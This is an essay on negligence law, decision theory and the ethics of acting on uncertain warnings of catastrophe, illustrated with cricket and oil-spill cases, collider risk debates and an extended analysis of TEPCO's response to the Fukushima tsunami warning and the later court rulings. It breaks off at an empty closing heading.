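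The earlier cases that Hand reviewed show that a warning can make an attendant's absence negligent by raising P, the probability of an accident. His court had upheld a finding of negligence where a barge was left unattended despite storm warnings. It had excused another vessel whose attendant was away for the night when a storm arose, because no danger had been apparent.

Dividing both sides of the formula by L shows that someone owes the precaution when the probability of disaster exceeds B/L. If a $50 million precaution would certainly prevent a $10 billion disaster, the threshold is 0.5 per cent. For a $1 trillion disaster, it is 0.005 per cent. This arithmetic is the whole argument that severity lowers the probability needed for a duty. Most precautions only reduce a risk, however, so the burden should be compared with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would remove.

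### Acting on a warning that is probably false

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and, before any warning, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. A $50 million measure would halve the risk. The expected loss is $10 million, so the measure would reduce it by $5 million, a tenth of what the measure costs. An institution would be sensible to decline it.

Then an expert warns that the danger is real, meaning that the disaster will happen unless somebody prevents it. The expert would give this warning 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 5 per cent of the time if it were not. Imagine 100,000 institutions in the same position. The danger is real for 100 of them, and 80 of those receive a warning. It is not real for the other 99,900, but 4,995 of those receive a warning too. Only 80 of the 5,075 warnings are true, or about 1.6 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising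 a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(danger, given the warning) = (0.8 × 0.001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0158

The expected loss is now about $158 million. Halving the risk would reduce it by about $79 million, more than the $50 million the measure costs. The institution should therefore take the measure, even though there is a 98 per cent chance that the warning is a false alarm.

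If all 5,075 institutions took the measure, they would spend about $254 billion in total and prevent 40 disasters costing $400 billion. Nearly all of them would have spent the money without preventing a disaster, and they might feel foolish afterwards, but the policy would still have been right. The measure breaks even when a warning has a 1 per cent chance of being true, so an institution that acted only on warnings more likely to be true than false would be setting its threshold fifty times too high.

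The result depends on how reliable the source is. A warning from an expert who gave false warnings 10 per cent of the time instead of 5 would raise the probability only to about 0.8 per cent, and the measure would then remove $40 million of expected loss, which is less than its price. A recipient can therefore have a good reason to do less about a warning of a terrible harm, but the reason has to concern the probability, the size of the harm or the burden, and it has to be more than that the harm probably won't happen.

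### A cricket ball and an oil spill

English judges reached similar conclusions without using algebra. On 9 August 1947, a batsman at a cricket ground in Manchester hit a ball over the fence, and it struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house almost 100 yards away. Batsmen had hit balls into the road about six times in some thirty years. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Stone argued before the House of Lords that even one such ball was a warning to the club. Lord Porter replied that a remote possibility of injury was not enough, and that injury had to be probable enough for a reasonable man to anticipate it.

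The Law Lords found that the club was not negligent, although they thought the accident was foreseeable. *Negligence* (1951), a commentary in the New Zealand Law Journal, sets out their reasons. Lord Oaksey thought life would be almost impossible for anyone who took precautions against every foreseeable risk. Lord Radcliffe thought a reasonable man would not have stopped playing cricket at the ground or raised the fence. Lord Normand, however, called the issue finely balanced, noting that a cricket ball can cause serious injury.

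Lord Porter also thought the club was in a stronger position if the risk was so small that it had never occurred to anyone than if the members had considered it and decided not to do very much. Applied broadly, this reasoning would favour institutions that failed to imagine a harm over those that looked into it. It makes sense only where the risk is so small that a careful person would not think of it.

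Fifteen years later Lord Reid, who had sat in the cricket case, explained its limits in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966). In October 1951 engineers on the Wagon Mound had carelessly let a lot of furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil collected around a wharf where welders were repairing two ships. Furnace oil is extremely difficult to ignite in the open, but two days later it caught fire, probably because hot metal fell on something flammable floating in it. The fire badly damaged both ships.

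The trial judge found that the Wagon Mound's officers would have thought a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances, and concluded that they could not reasonably have foreseen it. The Privy Council disagreed. Lord Reid held that a reasonable man neglects a small but real risk only if he has a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, because discharging the oil was an offence and wasted money, and he could have stopped it at once.

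Hand's formula fits both decisions. The cricket club faced a tiny probability of injuring one person, and it could have removed the risk only by building a higher fence or giving up the game. The engineer also faced a small probability, but the potential harm was large and preventing it was no burden. Lord Reid added an exclusion that the formula lacks, for possibilities so far-fetched that no reasonable man would pay attention to them. He weighed the rest against the difficulty of removing them. Evidence can show that a danger is not far-fetched, and Lord Reid thought the engineer probably ought to have known that such oil had caught fire on water before.

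### Big bang, low bar

Philosophers came to the same idea by asking how scientists decide what to believe. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

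Heather Douglas developed the argument into a claim about responsibility. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she observes that emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home someone who is could be fatal. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both institutions choose which error to risk by comparing the harm each could cause.

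Drawing on Douglas, Price proposed the slogan "big bang, low bar" while criticising the journal *Nature* for dismissing warnings about artificial intelligence. It means that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Somebody who wants to set aside a warning of catastrophe therefore has to be much surer than somebody who wants to take it seriously.

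The principle also affects how to read a report that found no evidence of danger. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, apply it to cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can occur in a tabletop device at room temperature. A US Department of Energy panel concluded in 1989 that the experiments gave no convincing evidence of a useful source of energy. Messinger and colleagues object that the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against the phenomenon, because dismissing a real source of clean energy would be a very large loss. Some of them work in the field, as they disclose, but the distinction between lacking evidence for something and having evidence against it is sound, and it applies to any warning. A finding of "no proof of danger" is compatible with a 2 per cent chance of disaster, which in the worked example is twice the probability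 needed to justify the $50 million measure.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected to Rudner that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. The same evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the scientist cannot tell from the hypothesis which use somebody has in mind. This division of labour is attractive for an institution because its analysts could report a probability and leave the board to weigh the consequences.

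Douglas replies that the analysts make choices before they reach a number. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Calling a doubtful slide healthy risks making dioxin look safer than it is, and calling it cancerous risks needless regulation. Analysts who report only well-established dangers to their board make a similar choice on its behalf, and the board never learns what they left out. Jeffrey's division can still work if the analysts report their doubtful judgements along with their number.

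### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities matter whenever the harm is large enough, anyone can create an obligation by describing a large enough harm. A stranger could threaten to kill a trillion people by magic unless a passer-by hands over a wallet. Even if the passer-by thinks it almost impossible that the stranger has this power, the stranger can name more victims until the expected loss exceeds the value of the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies faith in God.

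Price concedes that the objection is reasonable and answers that any practical response must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. That helps with magicians but creates a difficulty. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), Price argues that catastrophic risks from new technologies are likely to be novel and hard to study, so scientists who warn of them may have to speculate and may lose their standing for it. A recipient who listens only to people of good reputation could dismiss the warnings that matter most.

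A better reply, which follows from the arithmetic in the worked example, is that a warning raises the probability of a danger only if the source is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. The mugger would make the same threat with or without magical powers, so the threat is not evidence of them. Similarly, an expert who gave warnings 80 per cent of the time whether or not the danger was real would leave the probability at 1 in 1,000. A serious warning differs from a mugging because it comes with evidence that the sender would probably not have if the danger were imaginary, such as test results or a record of near misses.

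This does not fully answer someone who thinks that even the original, unrevised probability, multiplied by a trillion deaths, is enough to justify paying the mugger. But one can invent equally improbable catastrophes on that scale that would follow from paying him, and there is no evidence for preferring one invention to another. It is sensible to require some specific evidence before multiplying, much as Lord Reid excluded far-fetched risks. Nobody has shown exactly how much evidence to require, so this reply justifies refusing the mugger but does not settle every harder case.

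### Risks that seem too small to count

How improbable a disaster must be before a warning may be set aside became a practical question around 2000, when physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States were preparing to run a new particle collider. Some members of the public worried that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also used the Moon's long survival and the observed rate of supernovae to calculate upper limits on the risk. One group's main limit was 2 in 100 million over ten years, which the group described as safe.

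Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the group that had calculated the limit called this multiplication "absurd", which is understandable, since an American runs about the same risk each year of dying in a shark attack and rightly ignores it. But a risk that is negligible to each person may not be negligible to an institution that imposes it on everyone. Using British rules on nuclear waste as a benchmark, Kent calculated that the risk of killing the whole population should be no higher than 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, and many orders of magnitude lower if the lives of future generations count.

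A limit of 2 in 100 million means that the evidence could not rule out a risk of that size, not that anyone thought the risk was so high. Kent noted that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was right, but he argued that the limit was not reassuring by itself. The physicists who had calculated another set of limits withdrew their claim that those limits were reassuring by themselves.

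Estimates of very small probabilities also tend to be unreliable. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is giving the probability assuming the calculation is sound. Suppose an expert puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the expert's argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1 in a million to the risk, a thousand times the expert's figure. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano reportedly once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> (*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, 2017), but no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

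The probability below which an institution may ignore a risk should depend on the burden of removing it. An institution may neglect a very small risk if removing it would be expensive, but not if removing it would cost almost nothing. A fixed cutoff would be convenient but easy to abuse, because a company could divide one dangerous programme into a thousand parts and declare the risk from each negligible.

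### Precautions that do harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a prominent critic of the idea that institutions should avoid anything that might cause a disaster. He argues that precautions carry risks too, so such a rule would forbid both the activity and the steps taken to prevent it. For example, a health agency that withholds a batch of vaccine because it might contain live polio virus leaves children exposed to polio.

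This objection is decisive against any rule that considers only one side. Hand's formula still holds, because the burden of a precaution includes any harm it may do, but counting that harm can change the answer. In the worked example, the $50 million measure is worth about $29 million more than it costs once the expert has given the warning. If the measure had a 1 in 300 chance of causing another $10 billion disaster, that would add $33 million to its burden, and the institution should not take it. Institutions should also count the benefits they would forgo and the burden on society of responding to false alarms. Cold fusion shows that the forgone benefits can be large, since Messinger and colleagues use "big bang, low bar" to argue against shutting down a line of research.

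Kent considered the objection that the collider might lead to discoveries that would save many lives. He accepted that such benefits could justify a risk, but denied that they could make it negligible. An institution that relies on the benefits of an activity should therefore admit the risk and argue that it is worth taking. This is more honest than calling the risk zero, and it lets the people exposed to the risk disagree.

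### When nobody knows the probability

The worked example assumed a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, but real institutions often have no such figure. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying life on Earth had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

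One response is to ignore probabilities and prepare for the worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed such a rule, called minimax, which Jeffrey described as "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". In the worked example, an institution following this rule would be willing to spend up to $5 billion to halve the risk, however unreliable the source of the warning, which is plainly too much.

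The precautionary principle is usually more moderate. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Philosophers have tried to say when stronger precautions are reasonable. Stephen Gardiner would limit worst-case reasoning to realistic threats, and only when decision makers have no reliable probabilities, could not accept the worst outcome and care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk. Daniel Steel wants precautions to be proportionate to the plausibility and severity of the threat, and rejects any version of the principle that would forbid the precautions it recommends.

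Terms such as "realistic" and "plausible" do, to some extent, bring probabilities back under another name, but a rough judgement is easier to make than a precise one. Price adds that most risk management relies on imprecise, contested probabilities, and that nobody can avoid using them when doing nothing is one of the options. The institution in the worked example needs to know only whether the probability of disaster is above or below 1 per cent, the point at which the measure breaks even. If competent people disagree about whether it is 3 per cent or 30, the institution should do the same thing either way, but if they disagree about whether it is 0.1 per cent or 3, it has a strong reason to find out more.

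### Inquiring before mitigating

A warning can be too weak to create a duty to mitigate but strong enough to create a duty to inquire. The table extends the worked example to show how much weaker it can be. The last column gives the most an inquiry could be worth if it correctly determined whether the danger was real, and did so in time to act.

| Situation | Probability of disaster | Expected loss removed by the $50 million measure | Mitigate at once, if inquiry is impossible? | Most an inquiry could be worth |
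|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.1% | $5 million | No | $5 million |
| Warning from a source with 10% false warnings | 0.8% | $40 million | No | $39 million |
| Warning from a source with 5% false warnings | 1.6% | $79 million | Yes | $49 million |

The weaker warning does not justify the measure, but it would justify spending tens of millions of dollars to learn whether the danger is real. Even the stronger warning is a reason to inquire first if there is time, because an inquiry would probably save the institution the cost of a useless precaution. Jeffrey made the same point with an example from Plato, in which Socrates urges Meno to keep inquiring even though they may never learn anything. Jeffrey calculated that this could be rational with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, if the knowledge would be valuable enough.

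The duty to inquire also makes Pascal's mugging and the problem of unknown probabilities much less serious. An institution that uses "big bang, low bar" to decide what to investigate will still be able to function, because most baseless warnings fail a brief check. The 1989 panel on cold fusion took a similar position. It opposed special funding but favoured modest support for careful experiments to confirm or disprove the reports of excess heat.

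An inquiry takes time, and it can reach the wrong answer. In Sydney the manager of the wharf saw the Wagon Mound's oil around his piers, feared a fire and stopped his welders. He consulted the manager of the wharf where the ship had been taking on oil and, after further consultation, was assured that it was safe to continue. He restarted the work, and the fire broke out two days later. He had done what a duty to inquire seems to require, but the question deserved closer scrutiny. Kent recommended that, where the possible harm is global, people agree on the acceptable risk beforehand, do the research well in advance and involve experts with no stake in the project. In an earlier paper on the collider, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he also wanted a devil's advocate to look for flaws in the case for safety. The wharf manager could have kept his welders idle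 while he asked for a second opinion, though this would have delayed the repairs somewhat.

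## When a disputed warning is credible enough to bind: Fukushima

When experts disagree about a warning, asking for more research is the easiest response to defend. Managers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) chose it in July 2008, after receiving a calculation that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami from a magnitude 9.0 earthquake flooded the site and knocked out almost all power to the four units, and three reactors melted down. Japanese inquiries and courts have since examined largely the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions about whether the warning required more than research.

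### The evaluation of 2002

In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for working out what tsunamis a nuclear plant should withstand. The method was based on the assumption that no large tsunami would start in the Japan Trench off Fukushima, where one of the Earth's plates slides beneath another. Five months later a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term evaluation that contradicted this assumption. Its seismologists thought that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the trench between Sanriku in the north and Boso in the south. Tsunami earthquakes raise far bigger waves than their shaking would suggest.

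The Tokyo High Court explained the seismologists' reasoning in a June 2025 judgment, which the Courts of Japan have put online. They counted three such earthquakes in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, and assumed that these events strike at random at a constant average rate. At that rate one would expect 0.225 earthquakes in 30 years, so the probability of at least one is

1 − e<sup>−0.225</sup> ≈ 0.20

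They put the probability at about 6 per cent over 30 years for any stretch of about 200 kilometres, such as the one off Fukushima.

None of the three earthquakes had happened off Fukushima. The seismologists included that stretch because the plates had the same broad structure along the whole trench. Disaster officials in the Cabinet Office doubted that this justified heavy spending. They would have preferred the headquarters not to publish, and they persuaded it to add a caveat about the limits of the data. In March 2003 the headquarters graded the reliability of its evaluations from A to D. Its evaluation of the tsunami earthquakes got an A for size but a C, meaning "rather low", for both location and probability.

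In August 2002, the nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked TEPCO to calculate what the evaluation implied for Fukushima Daiichi. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, and they agreed that TEPCO would ask a member of the headquarters how it had reached its view. The engineer asked a seismologist who had had objections to that view. TEPCO passed his reply on to NISA and said it would treat the evaluation as one possibility in a research project on tsunami probabilities. NISA did not object. TEPCO did not commission the calculation until January 2008, more than five years after NISA's request.

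### The 15.7-metre calculation

By then the government had issued new guidelines, and operators had to check their plants against any tsunami they could reasonably expect, even one with a very low probability. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* uses court testimony to reconstruct what followed. TEPCO's civil engineers decided around December 2007 to use the 2002 evaluation for the check. A subsidiary then modelled what would happen if an earthquake like that of 1896 struck off Fukushima. It estimated that the water would reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site but only 9.3 metres directly in front of Units 1 to 4.

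On 10 June 2008 the engineers took the result to Sakae Muto, who had just become deputy head of the nuclear division. According to the High Court, the figure surprised everyone who had not seen it before. A seawall alone would have had to be 10 metres high, on ground already 10 metres above sea level, although an offshore breakwater could have reduced this to about 3 metres. Muto asked how reliable the calculation was, what permits a breakwater would need and how the company might protect its equipment. The engineers told him that the evaluation gave no clear grounds for its view, but that the view could not be ruled out scientifically and a plan that ignored it would not pass NISA's review.

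At a second meeting, on 31 July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the evaluation, and to keep the existing design height until it had done so. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, testified that he "lost heart". His manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". A third engineer, Toshimichi Kaneto, expected the society to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, because TEPCO had no evidence that could overturn the evaluation. Kazuhiko Yamashita, a more senior manager, told prosecutors that he had thought it unrealistic to prepare for such a wave. He admitted that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

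Other nuclear operators accepted TEPCO's plan, although someone at Japan Atomic Power asked whether it was all right to delay in this way. Academics whom TEPCO consulted in October also accepted it, and one thought that planning for the tsunami in the headquarters' evaluation would be quite excessive. But in December another academic told TEPCO that it would need positive evidence to disregard the evaluation. Meanwhile, Japan Atomic Power began raising an embankment and fitting waterproof doors at its Tokai No. 2 plant, and finished in September 2009.

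TEPCO's chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and its president, Masataka Shimizu, attended a meeting in February 2009 at which a department head mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. Nobody asked him why they thought so. That July the civil engineers proposed a cross-departmental team, because they could design sea walls but did not know what floodwater would do to a reactor. Another manager asked Sakai whether he could expect busy manufacturers to work on the problem when nobody had settled the water level. Sakai conceded the point, and the company did not set up such a team until August 2010. Muto's referral meant that the engineers could not settle the water level themselves, and their colleagues would not start work until it was settled.

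On 3 March 2011, eight days before the disaster, TEPCO staff met officials who were preparing a new edition of the evaluation. The draft warned that huge tsunamis had repeatedly struck the coasts of Miyagi and Fukushima. The staff asked for different wording, and by 8 March the officials had added that there was not enough data to know whether earthquakes like the one in the year 869 had recurred.

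### Whether anyone could have imagined it

In June 2012 TEPCO reported that its employees had never imagined, and "could not possibly have imagined", an earthquake and tsunami on this scale. But the following month a commission of the Diet, Japan's parliament, found that the accident "could and should have been foreseen". JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* quotes the commission as calling it a "manmade disaster".

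TEPCO was right that the earthquake was larger than the 2002 evaluation had estimated, at magnitude 9.0 rather than about 8.2, but a smaller earthquake could also have endangered the plant. The High Court held that the executives needed to foresee only a tsunami that rose above the 10-metre ground, even slightly. The plant had no defences against such a wave, and its emergency power equipment was on the ground floors and in the basements. The court's test in effect treats two harms as one kind when they call for the same precautions. By that standard, TEPCO's engineers had imagined the harm, estimated the tsunami's height and begun designing walls against it.

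Some of TEPCO's own staff were dissatisfied with the claim. Takafumi Anegawa, a nuclear engineer, thought the company could never run a reactor again if it showed no more remorse than that. His team produced a second report in March 2013, over fierce opposition from colleagues who felt it would betray former managers facing possible lawsuits. Okuyama notes that even this report left out the engineers' rejected proposals, which the public learned about only from the trials.

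So TEPCO either failed to believe the warning or failed to act on it, and there is evidence for both. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department and later ran the plant during the accident, evidently doubted the warning. He told investigators that academics could say such a tsunami was possible "as much as they like", but that this was not enough to justify designing for one. But the paper that TEPCO's engineers showed other operators after the July meeting conceded that they had no seismological data to refute the evaluation. It also said that TEPCO could not build the necessary defences quickly, which would be a reason for not acting even if the warning was right.

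### What the courts decided

| Date | Court | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Criminal charges against three executives | Acquittal |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Evacuees' claims against the state | State not liable |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholders' claim against five directors | Four directors to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Appeal against the acquittals | Acquittals upheld |
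| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Final criminal appeal | Acquittals upheld |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Appeal in the shareholders' case | Award reversed |

Prosecutors did not want to bring the criminal case. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an article by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, recounts how a review panel twice voted to charge Katsumata, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, who had been Muto's superior. A court-appointed lawyer then prosecuted them for negligence over the deaths of 44 hospital patients whom the authorities had to evacuate. Katsumata died in October 2024, before the final ruling.

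The acquittals depended on what the prosecution said the executives should have done. According to Maeda's (2025) legal commentary on the final decision, *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, the prosecution argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant until its defences were ready, not that it could have finished a sea wall in time. The appeal judges answered that a shutdown was a drastic step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, so the executives needed correspondingly strong grounds for expecting the tsunami. The Supreme Court found it reasonable to conclude that the evaluation had not shown a realistic possibility of a wave above 10 metres.

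The shareholders won in 2022 by relying on a smaller precaution, making the main buildings and equipment watertight. The Asahi's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* reports that the judges found "considerable scientific reliability" in the evaluation and called Muto's referral a "failure to take action". They thought TEPCO could have finished the watertight work in about two years and that it could have prevented the accident. The fifth director was also at fault, but only from July 2010, too late for his orders to have prevented the accident. The award covered 7.1 trillion yen in compensation to victims, 4.6 trillion for decontamination and 1.6 trillion for decommissioning.

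Civil claimants do not have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, which may partly explain why the acquittals and the award differ. This difference in the standard of proof cannot explain why the High Court reversed the award, because that happened within the same civil case. In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Hamabe, a law professor who prefers the 2022 ruling, wrote in July 2025 that the case had gone to the Supreme Court. That court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so the reversal may not be final.

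The Supreme Court rejected the evacuees' claims against the state in June 2022 because it was not convinced that an order to TEPCO would have prevented the accident. The Tokyo High Court applied the same reasoning in *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024), another evacuees' case, and held that the state was not liable whether or not anyone could have foreseen the tsunami. Prevention was doubtful because the 2008 calculation put the highest water at the southern end of the site, while the real tsunami covered the whole area around the main buildings. A wall built to match the calculation might not have kept it out.

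Courts have since followed the 2022 ruling. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more group lawsuits, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. That September a court in Osaka again cleared the state but ordered TEPCO to pay some of the 221 claimants about 90 million yen in total, according to Zhang's Xinhua report *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026). These rulings are weak evidence of whether the warning was credible, because even if the state had wrongly ignored a sound warning, it would still win if its orders would have made no difference.

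### What the warning had to justify

The two judgments in the shareholders' case differ mainly on how large a precaution the warning had to justify. The High Court reasoned that directors have a duty to order tsunami defences only if the tsunami they had been warned of could plausibly come at any time. On its reasoning, directors who faced that risk could not run the reactors for years while builders finished the defences, so their duty would have been to shut the plant.

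A shutdown would have been expensive. TEPCO would also have had to close Fukushima Daini, a second plant nearby, because the calculation showed water reaching the main buildings there too. Together the two plants generated electricity equal to about 23 per cent of annual demand in TEPCO's area. Nuclear fuel cost around half a yen per kilowatt-hour, while fuel for the thermal plants that would have replaced them cost 7 to 11 yen. The judges concluded that the evidence had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown even to people mainly worried about its effects on households and businesses, and they held that the evaluation did not meet that standard.

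The conclusion is reasonable given that premise, because an expensive precaution does need better evidence than a cheap one. The premise itself is much weaker, because it treats a danger as either too uncertain to require any defences or so pressing that only a shutdown is enough, when many risks lie in between. The High Court itself acknowledged that the law at the time did not require a shutdown because of the 2008 calculation. Yamashita had also told the directors in 2009 that NISA's review rules allowed operators to carry out construction work after submitting their final reports, though he added that expectations were changing.

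The High Court considered watertight rooms and rejected them for two reasons. The work would have taken two years, and a tsunami could have come before it was finished. It also reasoned that before 2011 engineers protected nuclear plants mainly by keeping the sea off the site, so nobody would have relied on doors alone against water 3 to 5 metres deep. The first reason is weaker, because a precaution that takes two years to build still protects the plant afterwards. The second has some merit, since it is easy to think of watertight doors once one knows how the plant flooded. But in February 2008 TEPCO staff had already prepared slides for a meeting with the directors that proposed strengthening the buildings against a tsunami and sealing their doors better, although they were planning for a smaller wave, of 7.7 metres or more.

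TEPCO's probability studies can be used to estimate how much such measures might have been worth. One from 2004 put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at Unit 4 at just under 1 in 100,000 a year. Another, which the contractor delivered only after the accident, put it at just under 1 in 10,000. For a loss of 13.3 trillion yen, the expected annual loss is at most about 130 million yen using the first figure and 1.3 billion using the second. These sums would probably not justify closing two plants, but over a plant's remaining life they could justify substantial work on doors and pumps. The methods were still immature, and the tenfold difference between the estimates was itself a reason to investigate further.

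### Official sources and divided experts

The 2022 judges gave the evaluation weight because a government body had produced it with the country's leading seismologists. The High Court agreed that operators should respect such a source, but held that each institution could still judge for itself what precautions to take. It also noted that other public bodies, including Fukushima prefecture and the Central Disaster Management Council, which advises the cabinet, had not planned for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. The shareholders replied that the council had limited money and had chosen to plan for earthquakes known to have happened. They were right that a body can leave a hazard out of its plans for budgetary reasons without doubting that the hazard is real.

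The High Court also counted the seismologists' motives against the evaluation. They had disagreed about where the 1611 earthquake occurred, and an official suggested placing it off Sanriku "as a warning". The chairman worried that counting fewer earthquakes would lower the probability and weaken the message. People who receive a warning are entitled to know whether scientists chose a figure for its accuracy or for its effect. The choice mattered less here than the court implied, because leaving out the 1611 earthquake lowers the 30-year probability for the whole trench only from about 20 per cent to about 14. The more serious doubt was whether such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima at all.

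The Japan Society of Civil Engineers had asked seismologists about exactly that. In 2004 six of them divided their confidence between two possibilities, that tsunami earthquakes occur only where they are known to have occurred and that they can occur anywhere along the trench. Two put all their confidence in the second, two split it equally, and two gave the second 30 per cent. The average was 60 per cent. In 2008 eight seismologists chose among three possibilities:

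- only in the known places: 32.5 per cent
- anywhere, but with less movement in the south: 28.75 per cent
- anywhere, and just as strong in the south: 38.75 per cent

The shareholders saw this as substantial support for the evaluation, while the High Court thought it showed a strong opposing view. Both descriptions are accurate, but they have different consequences for someone deciding what to do. Even without the two seismologists who were certain in 2004, the others gave an average weight of 40 per cent to the view that implied danger to the plant. Weighting a 6 per cent chance of an earthquake off Fukushima by 40 per cent gives 2.4 per cent, which is still high for a nuclear plant, although not every such earthquake would have flooded the site. In 2008 TEPCO also modelled a milder possibility, an earthquake like that of 1677, the southernmost of the three, and the water still came more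 than 3 metres above the ground.

When experts disagree about a warning, the recipient should therefore lower their estimate of the danger roughly in proportion to the doubters' support. If half the experts doubt the warning, the expected loss might fall by half, and a precaution that was worth ten times its cost would still be worth five times its cost. Someone who requires a consensus before acting is treating the danger as zero until the last doubters are persuaded.

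### Why urgency is a poor test

The High Court put great weight on the fact that nobody had felt any urgency. The civil engineers had not thought a tsunami was imminent. They had wanted to use the evaluation largely because one of NISA's reviewers supported it and they needed to pass the review. The academics and regulators who heard about Muto's plan felt no urgency either. This is good evidence that Muto did not knowingly gamble with an imminent danger, and it bears on how much blame he deserves.

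Urgency is a poor test of whether an institution must act on a warning of a rare harm. The seismologists had assumed that the probability was the same every year, so the danger would never have looked closer from one year to the next. An institution that waits for a rare harm to seem imminent will usually wait until it happens. Hamabe reports critics' objection that the ruling excuses executives who know of a serious risk if it is not imminent. Urgency is more useful for choosing between precautions, because only an imminent danger would clearly have justified an immediate shutdown.

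The High Court seems to have been uneasy about the standard it applied. It added that, after the accident, directors of nuclear operators should face a stricter duty and that less specific grounds should be enough to create it. It did not expect seismologists to become much better at predicting tsunami earthquakes. Lord Mersey similarly declined to blame the Titanic's captain but said the same conduct would be negligent in future. In both cases the standard rose because of the disaster, although the science available to a careful recipient had hardly changed.

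### The tests proposed by Clarke and Eddy

Richard Clarke, whose own warnings about al Qaeda had gone unanswered, wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R. P. Eddy. In a talk about the book, covered by MIT News, he said that a warning deserves attention if it comes from a recognised expert in the relevant field who has studied the data and invited colleagues to prove the warning wrong, and if those colleagues cannot do so. Clarke did not require other experts to agree, and he listed the question "Who else believes you?" among the ways decision makers put warnings aside.

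The 2002 evaluation does well on these tests. Leading seismologists wrote it using the historical record, and TEPCO's engineers could find nothing to refute it. But nobody could have refuted it, because a 400-year record cannot show that an earthquake which might happen less than once in 400 years is impossible. A failed attempt to refute a claim is good evidence for it only if the attempt could have succeeded. The High Court therefore had some reason to ask for positive evidence as well, though it asked for enough to justify a shutdown.

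At the same event, Clarke himself warned that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, when the consensus estimate, according to MIT News, was 3 metres by 2100. Clarke is an expert on security, not ice sheets, so by his own standard these figures are only as credible as the scientists behind them. A coastal city that heard them would have reason to ask those scientists for their evidence, but not yet to move its port. Clarke's tests help institutions decide which warnings deserve an inquiry, but not how much they must spend on a warning that passes.

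### When further study is an answer

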